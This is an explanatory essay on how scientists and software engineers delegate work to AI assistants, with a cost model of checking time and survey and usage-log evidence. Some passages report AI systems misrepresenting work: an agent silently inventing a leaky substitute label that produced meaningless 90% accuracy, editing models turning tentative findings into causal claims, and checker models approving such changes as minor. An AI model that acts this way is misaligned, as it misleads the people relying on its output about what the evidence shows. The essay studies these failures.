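# How experts use AI assistants: routine tasks, expert judgement and checking

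## The tasks in expert work and the cost of checking them

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose language model that people use by conversation or inside a work tool like a code editor or word processor. Academics, software engineers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals use assistants heavily to correct text, look for sources and ideas, and find bugs in programs. Many of them insist on making decisions themselves when those decisions require deep knowledge of their field. These habits and reservations have led to the common advice that experts should delegate routine tasks and keep the decisions that need their judgement.

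Some assistants work as agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as running code and editing files, before reporting back. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes the user's role from doing the work to steering it by framing the problem, deciding what to hand over and checking the result.

### A profession as a bundle of tasks

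Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) divide these into expert tasks, which need the most training, and supporting tasks, which need less. Accounting clerks once recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and solved problems that required specialised knowledge. Computers took over much of the recording, and the clerks kept the problem-solving.

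A supporting task is not always easy to give away. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which most professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows the reason for the expense. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish occupations by this difficulty. In a weak bundle, an employer can split off a task cheaply and let AI do it. In a strong bundle, nobody can reassign tasks one by one, so AI helps the worker without replacing them in any part of the job. Direct evidence on how AI regroups tasks within real projects is still limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), so it is hard to say where a particular research group or software team falls.

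### Kinds of task

For the purposes of delegation, a routine task is a recurring part of expert work whose result a competent person can check with less effort than it takes to produce. Examples include converting eighty references to a journal's citation style and writing the repetitive code that copies the fields of a web form into a database.

Economists have long used the word "routine" differently. For Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a task was routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Tasks that people can do without being able to state the rules, such as reading messy handwriting on a cheque, counted as nonroutine. This distinction made sense while programmers had to spell out every step. Language models now do many things for which nobody can write the rules, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some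 Simple Economics of AGI*, propose dividing work by whether people can measure it instead.

A task can be routine in the sense that it follows explicit rules but not in the sense that it is quick to check, or the other way round. Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand follows explicit rules, but checking the sum takes as long as doing the addition. Smoothing a clumsy paragraph follows no rules that anyone could program, but its author can see at a glance whether the new version still means the same thing.

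Proofreading means correcting the language or form of a text without changing what it claims. A researcher might have an assistant fix the articles and verb tenses in a methods section, and a programmer might have it correct the wording of error messages. Changing "is associated with" to "causes" is not proofreading, because it changes the claim.

Exploration means using an assistant to find sources, ideas or approaches before committing to any of them. A researcher writing a paper might ask which earlier studies measured the same effect. A programmer new to a project might ask which files handle logins, or which existing libraries can read an unusual file format.

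Debugging is finding and removing the cause of a fault in a program. Researchers do it when their papers depend on code, for example when an analysis script joins two tables and counts some patients twice. In a software project, the fault might be an app that crashes when a user leaves the date field empty, and hiding the crash message would leave the cause in place.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) disclose all three uses in their paper on *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built from the real work of 44 occupations. They used AI models to help with the literature review and the paper's wording, and coding assistants to help find and fix bugs. Each task is routine only when the result takes little effort to check, which varies from case to case.

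Domain-critical judgement means making decisions that the value of the result depends on and that take deep knowledge of the field to make or assess. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), thirteen climate scientists worked with an assistant on a report about the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Observations, indirect records of past climate and computer models conflict, so the scientists had to decide how much weight to give each, and they could not check those decisions by experiment. Buck and colleagues call such work "verification-poor", in contrast to verification-rich tasks like code optimisation, where a program can try a candidate and measure the result at once.

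In the software case, Ma and colleagues asked 20 professionals to prototype a tool that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data with no record of who had left. When the researchers gave the brief to an agent, it made a substitute for the missing record from the same variables it then used for prediction, a fault called label leakage. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more was therefore meaningless. A person needs to know the field to see this problem and to decide what the data can still support.

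### When delegating saves time

Suppose an expert could do a task alone in *d* minutes. Handing it over takes *a* minutes to ask, including any explanation of the context, and *c* minutes to check what comes back. With probability *p* the output fails the check, and the expert then spends *r* minutes redoing the work. Asking and checking cost time on every occasion and redoing only on the share *p*, so delegating saves time on average when

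*a* + *c* + *p·r* < *d*

Two invented cases illustrate how much depends on the checking time, *c*. In the first, a researcher needs a script that redraws a paper's figures in a journal's format, and could write it in an hour. Asking an assistant takes 5 minutes, and checking the output by looking at the figures takes 10. Three outputs in ten fail, and the researcher then has to do the full hour's work. Delegating therefore takes 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes on average, which saves 27 minutes.

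If the same researcher asks for a paragraph on what earlier studies found about a disputed effect, checking it means opening the cited papers, which takes 45 minutes. The other numbers stay the same, so the total time is 5 + 45 + 18 = 68 minutes, eight more than working alone.

In this example, delegation breaks even when the check takes 37 minutes. With the ten-minute check, it would save time until three in four outputs failed. With the 45-minute check, it saves time only if fewer than one in six fail, and even an assistant that never failed would save just ten minutes.

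Patwardhan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with measured values, on 220 of their benchmark's tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o produced its attempts 327 times faster than the experts, but reviewers preferred its work to the human version only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried GPT-4o once and then redid whatever fell short would have worked at 0.87 times normal speed. With GPT-5, whose work reviewers preferred 39% of the time, the expert would have worked at 1.12 times normal speed. A model has to succeed around 28% of the time for the expert to break even, because the review alone takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

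An expert can also ask again instead of redoing a failed task by hand. If every attempt has the same chance of success and redoing a task takes as long as doing it, both approaches save time exactly when *a* + *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Retrying only makes the gain or loss larger. With repeated attempts, GPT-4o's 0.87 drops to 0.46 and GPT-5's 1.12 rises to 1.39.

The least certain number in the calculation is *r*. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a losing attempt was worthless, though their reviewers most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human's. Lijo (2026) recomputed the result in *Counting the Bandages* with *r* ranging from zero to a full redo, and got speedups between 1.12 and 3.56.

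Later models have lowered *p*. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* puts the average saving at about three hours on a seven-hour task. But lowering *p* doesn't reduce *c*. Lijo points out that if somebody still spends 109 minutes reviewing a 404-minute task, even an instant and perfect model could make the work at most 3.7 times faster.

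As assistants improve, checking their output becomes the main part of the work. The time and knowledge needed to tell whether an output is right vary greatly between tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. Some data-processing programs take about as long to check as to write, and an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can make checking faster. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a programmer with a thorough set of tests can check any new version quickly. Expertise also helps, since someone who knows the field sees sooner when an answer is wrong. The same task can therefore be routine for a specialist and not for a newcomer.

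### Errors that pass the check

The condition above is misleading when an expert skips the check. Skipping it sets *c* to zero, and *p* also falls to zero because an output that nobody checks cannot fail a check. Delegation then takes five minutes and always appears worthwhile.

Lijo illustrates this with two imaginary analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more productive if only time is measured, but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

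The repair is to add the expected loss. Let *m* be the extra chance, over and above the expert's own error rate, that a fault gets through, and *L* the minutes it costs to deal with later. Delegation pays when

*a* + *c* + *p·r* + *m·L* < *d*

In the invented case with the ten-minute check, delegating saves 27 minutes. If it lets through one extra fault in fifty tasks, it still saves time overall as long as each fault wastes less than 22.5 hours. At one extra fault in ten tasks, the limit is four and a half hours. Lijo calls this limit the break-even defect cost, and computes it for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had picked because the model handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using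 the model saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in under 47 minutes. As Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the GDPval speedups leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Suppose a reader takes *k* minutes on average to find a fault that is there, *R* minutes to repair it on the spot and *L* minutes to deal with it later if it is missed. If *p* is the chance that a fault remains, another minute of checking saves about *p*(*L* − *R*)/*k* minutes, so checking is worthwhile until *p* falls to *k*/(*L* − *R*). With Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find a fault, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it later, that threshold is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten is faulty, the best check lasts around 12 minutes, and if one in a hundred is, it lasts less than one. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts are still faulty afterwards. A more reliable assistant therefore shortens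 the check without reducing the faults that remain, until so few drafts are faulty that checking no longer saves time.

The model assumes that checking for long enough always finds the error. This is doubtful for errors of omission, such as a literature summary that leaves out the one study contradicting it, because rereading the summary will not reveal the missing study.

Agents complicate the calculation because one check may cover many steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) splits a data scientist's job into defining the question, fetching data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting it. An agent can fetch, analyse and draft in one run, with a person checking only the draft. In a numerical example with three steps, the middle one takes 6 units of time by hand and nearly 12 with AI, so a person should do it if it is considered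 alone. Yet handing over all three steps and checking once takes 15.6 units, against 35.4 when each step goes to whoever does it faster. This result assumes that the final check catches faults from any step, but in the employee-attrition task an excellent accuracy figure masked a fault from an earlier step.

It also matters who bears *L*. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against a personal share of the loss, while the employer bears the rest. A worker who is poor at spotting errors can then rationally delegate and stop checking, even though this harms the employer. Choices in the model also change abruptly. The same happens in the invented case with a break-even of 37 minutes, where a colleague who checks in 36 minutes should delegate every such task and one who needs 38 should delegate none.

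Factors other than time also matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists a task's criticality, how hard its outcome is to validate and whether its effects can be undone among the features that bear on delegating it. In the condition, *c* and *L* cover all three.

### The usual advice as an argument

Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots in their paper with the line "They provided scalable execution, we provided intent and verification." It is a joke, and also a fair summary of how many experts would like to divide the work. As an argument, the advice to delegate the routine and keep the judgement has five premises:

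1. Experts can separate routine tasks from judgement.
2. Assistants make experts faster at routine tasks.
3. Errors in routine tasks are cheap to catch.
4. Assistants fall short on domain-critical judgement.
5. Delegating routine work leaves the expert's judgement intact.

Therefore experts should delegate their routine tasks and keep the judgement for themselves.

The premise about separation comes first because routine tasks can be delegated on their own only if they can be separated from expert judgement. An expert who delegates a literature search, for example, may also unknowingly delegate the decision about which evidence counts, which is part of the judgement. The premises about speed and errors that are easy to catch then support delegating. Checking is easy partly by definition, since a task that takes a lot of effort to check is not routine in the sense used here. It is still unclear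 how much proofreading, exploration and debugging meets that definition.

The claim that assistants fall short on judgement supports only the second half of the advice, and it may become outdated because *p* keeps falling. A weaker version could still hold. An assistant might judge as well as the expert on average and still be a bad choice if nobody can tell, without a lot of checking, which of its judgements are wrong.

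The last premise concerns the same expert's ability to check work some years later. A low *c* depends on knowing the field, and if people acquire and keep that knowledge partly by doing routine work, delegating that work now would make their checking slower or worse in the future. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar effect among junior staff, who would lose the practice they need to become the next generation of checkers.

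## What experts ask AI assistants to do

If experts already hand over routine tasks and keep the judgement to themselves, their requests to AI assistants should show it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each published a large study of scientists' use of AI assistants in November 2026. The evidence on software engineers comes mainly from surveys, along with one large sample of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

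### Scientists using ChatGPT

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is a study of 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. They analysed over half a million messages from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automatic classifier sorted each message by research activity, and the team saw only the labels. According to 智东西's Chinese news report on the study, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), the participants came from a pilot that began in July 2026, and 251 of them also answered a survey.

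Two activities make up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Reading and learning account for 28%, and writing and communication for 27%.

These labels are broader than the tasks in the advice. Writing can mean proofreading an abstract or drafting a discussion section, where the author decides how strongly to state a result. A scientist might use a summary to decide whether to read a paper, or might use it instead of reading the paper. The shares therefore don't show how much of this work is routine.

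During the study, 68% of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. This was a low threshold, since three messages were only about 1% of the roughly 320 that participants sent on average.

In about 35% of the messages about ideas, scientists gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on, and in 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea. Only 23% asked it to propose what to study, and the rest fitted none of these groups. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals while they were still looking for a direction, and usually brought their own question or idea once they got to specifics.

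Choosing what to study is a domain-critical judgement. In most of these messages the scientist took the first step in that choice, but it is unknown who made the final one. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports Liao's comment that it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that scientists who ask AI for ideas will choose the same popular topics.

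Peer review is a clearer case of experts using an assistant for judgement. A reviewer has to decide whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions, and many journals restrict or ban using AI for this. According to 许, more than a quarter of the scientists nevertheless used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Some may have asked for a verdict, and others only for help understanding an unfamiliar method.

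#### Follow-up requests

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. The rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

The follow-up rate can differ from *p*, the chance that an output fails the check. A scientist might ask for a shorter version of a good paragraph, or correct a wrong citation by hand without following up. Writing may have the highest rate simply because authors notice an awkward sentence at once and can ask for another in seconds.

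The link with expertise is harder to explain away, because it holds among requests of the same kind. Scientists may watch ChatGPT more closely when the work draws on deep knowledge, as the usual advice recommends, or ChatGPT may make more mistakes on harder requests. Labels alone can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

#### Estimated speed-ups

The surveyed scientists estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. Of the eight activities, research software had the highest ratio, at 2.83, and research administration had the lowest, at 1.35. The ratio for developing ideas was about two.

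The figure for administration is surprising if assistants help most with routine work. A likely reason is that forms and reports, like the expense claims that Autor and Thompson describe, depend on details that only the scientist knows. Supplying those details takes time even when the assistant writes the form perfectly.

These numbers are all the scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts them because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it. Everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and only about one in seven took part in the survey.

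When the survey asked about difficulties, 45.4% of the scientists named the time it takes to check and correct ChatGPT's output, more than named any other problem. A speed-up estimate that leaves out some of this time will be too high. If the one-hour script also needed half an hour of checking that its author forgot to count, the true speed-up would be 1.9 instead of 2.83.

Nearly all the respondents (98%) expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, and their reasons are more often about carrying out research than directing it. Of the 367 reasons OpenAI's team extracted from the written answers, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster and 23% were about finding more promising questions.

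### Scientists using Claude

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions, which Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues classified by field and task. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the sessions ran from 2 August to 30 September 2026 and all came from consumer plans. That leaves out researchers who use Claude through an account their university or employer pays for. Anthropic also estimated how researchers divide their working time, to compare it with how they use Claude.

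| Activity | Researchers' time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing made up 32.0% of sessions on Claude, close behind data analysis, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Scientists used Claude Code for data analysis about 1.7 times as much as the share of their working time spent on it would predict. Data gathering appeared less than half as often as its share of working time would predict.

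Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, about which activities matter most for research results. The scientists ranked ideation first and data gathering second, but researchers use Claude relatively little for either.

This could mean that scientists follow the usual advice and keep the important work for themselves, but Anthropic suggests other explanations. Gathering data often means physical work, such as running an experiment, which a chatbot cannot do. Scientists may also develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as data analysis. Some may prefer to think up their own ideas, and some may find Claude poor at it.

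Two further results are evidence against deliberate restraint as the main explanation. In a separate sample from Claude Science, another Anthropic product, ideation made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than its share of researchers' time. Researchers also use Claude more for tasks that AI can do well. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. The highest-rated fifth appeared on Claude about twice as often as the time researchers spend on those tasks would predict, and four times as often on Claude Code. Researchers hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks. Scientists seem to give Claude whatever it can do, and the ratings don't depend on whether a task is routine or needs judgement.

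#### Why the two studies differ

Ideation looks common in OpenAI's study and rare in Anthropic's, mostly because the two teams counted it differently. OpenAI reported that 68% of people sent at least three messages for ideation, while Anthropic reported that 4.2% of sessions were for ideation. If a scientist sent 320 messages and 4.2% were for ideation, that would be about 13 messages, well above the three needed to count towards OpenAI's 68%.

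The difference in data analysis is harder to explain. It is the largest category on Claude, but it was among the smallest in an earlier OpenAI report, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026). That report covers about 1.3 million people a week, whom OpenAI identified by research-oriented prompts that need graduate-level expertise to answer. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) notes that most of these users turned to ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share for analysis and calculation.

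Differences between the products probably explain part of this. A biologist might polish a grant application in ChatGPT and run the statistics in Claude Code, so each company would see only part of the biologist's work. The companies also categorize uses differently. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, reports a third mixture for Gemini, with general analysis, coding and manuscript preparation as its main uses in science.

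Classifiers also introduce bias. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared measures based on chat logs with a nationally representative survey of American workers, and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. A request to make a paragraph clearer may look like ordinary editing even when the paragraph contains a contested interpretation of the data. If the same bias affects the studies of scientists, those studies overstate routine-looking work and understate work that depends on knowledge of the field.

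### Social scientists and coding agents

Most people in the OpenAI and Anthropic samples had chosen to use the product, so the samples are weak evidence of what less eager researchers would delegate. Two Anthropic studies of social scientists give better evidence. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. About 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

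The second study, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), was an experiment with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Of these, 400 chosen at random received two months of access to Claude Code. The paper compares the tasks they used AI for with those of a control group.

| Task | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
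| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Access was assigned at random, so enthusiasm cannot explain the differences. The largest increase was for robustness checks, in which a researcher repeats an analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds. Running fifteen variants of a regression is tedious, and an agent can do it in minutes. Deciding which variants would really test the result takes judgement, and the survey answers don't show who made that decision.

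For each of these tasks, fewer than half of the researchers reported using AI, even though they had free access. But among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

Debugging is not a separate category in the figures above. However, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) found it among the five most common uses in 527 accounts of research programming, which researchers gave in their own words.

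### Software engineers

*Beyond Code Generation* (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, 2024) is an observational study of 24 professional software engineers who used ChatGPT in their own jobs for a week. The researchers read the conversations and surveyed the engineers at the end. The engineers asked for guidance on solving a problem or for an explanation of a topic more often than they asked for finished code. For example, an engineer might ask how to structure a database query and then write the query themselves.

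The sample was small, and the engineers used the tool in a chat window separate from their code. Still, a much larger survey a year later had broadly similar results. According to CIO Dive, respondents to the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were most likely to use AI for research, generating synthetic data and learning new concepts.

Agents now do much of the writing. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the 2025 survey with a smaller one from April 2026. The share of respondents who used agents at work every day rose from 14% to 37%, and the share who used them at all almost doubled, to 59%. Daily use was 40% among developers and 28% among academic researchers. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers use agents less because they have fewer workplace productivity targets and may still worry about accuracy.

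*The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarises a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier. In SlashData's survey *AI in the Developer Workflow*, 49% of developers who used AI assistants said they used them to generate code, the most common use.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more domain expertise got more work out of each instruction.

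This nearly reverses the pattern of 2024, when engineers in the earlier study often asked how to do something and then did it themselves. Engineers who use agents say what they want, and the agent works out how to do it.

#### What engineers hold back

In JetBrains' 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, developers generally wanted to hand mundane tasks to AI and stay in control of creative and complex ones. JetBrains makes programming tools, some with AI features.

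In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 76% of respondents did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, and 69% did not plan to use it for project planning. Refusing to delegate planning fits the usual advice, since planning decides what the software is for. Much of deployment, by contrast, consists of repeated steps that look routine, but a mistake can take a service offline for every customer. The objection there is to a large *L* in the formula, the harm from a fault that gets through. Both refusals date from before agent use grew rapidly, so some of these developers may have changed their minds.

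Experts who are willing to use an assistant may also be unwilling to let it work alone. According to VibecodedThis's blog summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on trends in agentic coding, engineers used AI in roughly 60% of their work but could fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks. This is compatible with AI writing half of the code, because an engineer who reads every change an agent makes has not fully delegated the task.

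Lack of trust appears to be part of the reason. Another Stack Overflow survey, *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), found that distrust of the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Experienced developers turned to technical documentation first, while those in early and middle career often started with AI. Only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone.

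In Sonar's survey of more than 1,100 developers, 72% of those who had tried AI coding tools used them every day. Sonar says tedious work still takes up about 24% of their week, since much of it has shifted to correcting and rewriting unreliable AI code. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the scientists in OpenAI's study made the same complaint, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to publicize it.

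### Comparing what experts say with what they do

Surveys and logs can each make up for some of the other's faults. Survey respondents may forget what they delegated, or prefer not to admit it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen whom 许 quotes, points to a huge gap between how widely scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it, though most journals allow the use if authors declare it. Survey respondents could be similarly reticent, especially about peer review. Logs avoid this problem but record only what happens inside the product. They leave out the time a researcher spends checking references in the library and the decision to discard an answer.

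Engineers say they want to control what gets built, and in Claude Code sessions they do make most of those planning decisions. Scientists also usually choose a direction first and then bring their own question to ChatGPT. The pattern extends beyond experts. According to a news item on Webull, Stanford researchers analysed Claude conversations and found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them and usually adapted the answers before using them.

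Many experts say that judgement should stay with them, but experts also bring judgement tasks to assistants, at least for a second opinion. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, and about a quarter of the messages about ideas asked it to propose something to study. These figures don't show whether the scientists accepted the assessments or proposals.

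Agents make routine work even harder to separate from expert judgement, because deciding how to do a task can also take judgement. In Ma and colleagues' employee-attrition task, the agent chose a substitute for missing data while carrying out the work, and that choice made the results meaningless. A log could show that a person made every planning decision, even though the agent made the decision that mattered. Dividing work into what to do and how to do it is therefore only a rough guide to whether the expert has kept the judgement.

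The samples limit all of these comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic study their own customers, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. It describes the pilot that produced the Stanford analysis, in which three outside institutions designed and ran studies on Claude data. Developer surveys have a similar problem, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026, from tools in the "development process" to tools or agents "in your role at work", so the new wording may explain part of any change from earlier years.

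This evidence covers almost only people who use assistants. In the national survey by Bick and colleagues, workers in many occupations used generative AI for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. Two statisticians with the same job may therefore delegate very different amounts of work, and company logs mostly record AI use by the one who delegates more.

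## Proofreading and editing

People often ask assistants to work on text they have already written. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper that National Review quotes, found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it. The sample, which the HBS AI Institute puts at about 1.1 million conversations, covers every kind of user. The two thirds also include requests for criticism, so the figure doesn't show how much of this work was routine.

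### Four activities under one name

Someone who asks an assistant to "go over" a draft may want it to correct the grammar, improve the style, criticise the argument, or look for factual and mathematical errors. Of these, only grammar correction always counts as proofreading in the sense used here. The author needs different knowledge to check each kind of help.

To check a grammar correction, the author needs to know what the sentence meant and know the language well enough to see that the meaning hasn't changed. Checking a change from "the results was" to "the results were" takes only a glance.

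An assistant that improves style picks new verbs, merges sentences and cuts qualifications, so the author has to know how strong the evidence is for each claim. "A fall" and "a marked fall" are both good English, but the data may support only one of them.

An assistant asked for criticism comments on the text without changing it. If it objects that the control group was too small, the author needs to know the field's methods well enough to tell whether this is true and whether it matters.

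When an assistant reports a factual or mathematical error, checking the report can take a minute with a calculator, if a percentage doesn't match its table, or a day, if the assistant alleges a gap in a proof. Errors that the assistant overlooked are harder to find, because authors have to read the paper as carefully as they would without the assistant.

An assistant's mistakes in correcting grammar or style end up in the paper unless the author catches them, while its mistakes in criticizing the paper or looking for errors change the text only if the author acts on them.

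### Gains in speed and language

The best-known experiment on AI writing help, now mostly of historical interest, is *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders rated their work 18% higher. However, the participants were writing new texts, and a good press release needs less factual precision than a paper's results section.

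*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of later trials, found that AI reliably makes writing faster but has mixed effects on its quality. The review suggests that weaker writers catch up on simple tasks largely by "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's text with little or no change.

The amount of help also matters. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which suggestions for whole paragraphs improved the writing but made writers feel less ownership of the text, while suggestions for single sentences did not improve it. Help with small things can still be useful when language is a barrier between writer and reader. In a 2025 trial by Wiles and colleagues, cited in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), AI help with résumés raised hiring by 8% on average.

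Researchers who write in a second language are in a similar position to those job seekers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) notes that they often bear extra costs for editing and translation, and finds that AI-assisted papers more often have first authors based outside English-speaking countries. The people with the most to gain from AI assistance are also adopting it fastest, according to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025).

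*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) links AI use to increases in output of 36% on the preprint server arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. Scholars with Asian names gained the most, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Names are only a rough guide to first language, and researchers who take up AI may have been getting more productive anyway. Still, the larger gain for people who probably struggled more with English is consistent with language having held them back.

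### One edited sentence

An invented study of older patients includes the sentence "Regular walking was associated with fewer falls and may help patients stay independent." An assistant told to tighten the prose might return "Regular walking reduced falls and helps patients stay independent." The new sentence is four words shorter and grammatical.

The researchers only recorded who walked and who fell. Frail people walk less and fall more, so walkers could have fewer falls even if walking prevented none. "Reduced" means that walking caused the difference, and showing that would normally take a trial that randomly assigns people to walk or not. Without "may", the sentence presents a guess about independence, which the researchers never measured, as a finding.

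The author knows that nobody assigned the participants to walk, and would spot the change in seconds with both versions side by side. A hired copy-editor who sees only the new version has no reason to question it, since another study could have justified the same sentence. With the whole manuscript, the copy-editor could look up the design, but would also have to know that it doesn't support the verb.

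Authors can miss such a change too. Someone who runs a study like this probably believes that walking helps, so the stronger sentence will look like what they meant, especially if they read a copy with no changes marked.

An overstated claim can spread beyond the paper. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites an analysis of news about correlational health research. When the university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate.

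### How often edits change the meaning

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences, each stating a scientific finding. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original. Another model judged this, and it matched the average opinion of human raters better than a typical single rater did. Four of the five models made tentative sentences more certain half to three quarters of the time.

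Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes no longer leaned towards overstatement, but an author would still have had to look for them.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary proofreading, because a paraphrase has to replace words that a proofreader would leave alone. People also distort findings. Using the same measure, Belem and colleagues found that 24% of human-written news versions differed from the original findings in certainty, compared with 44% to 75% of the news versions written by models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and more context.

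For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models often shifted the meaning. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America is not ready. In its grammar edit, the model wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps". The models also received an expert's comments on each draft, some of them about content, so a plain request to fix the commas would probably change less.

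One possible remedy is to have a second model compare the edit with the original. Kaliutau tested this on 80 passages with one planted change each, such as "some" to "all". When the planted change was the only difference, two of the four checking models wrongly approved at most one altered passage each, while another approved 34 out of 76. When a further model had also reworded the surrounding text, all four approved the planted change more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points. One checker approved a change from "often" to "always", describing it as minor. A short checklist, which told the models to compare features such as qualifications, frequency and causal claims, reduced wrong approvals to at most one each for three of the models, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

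#### Uniform style

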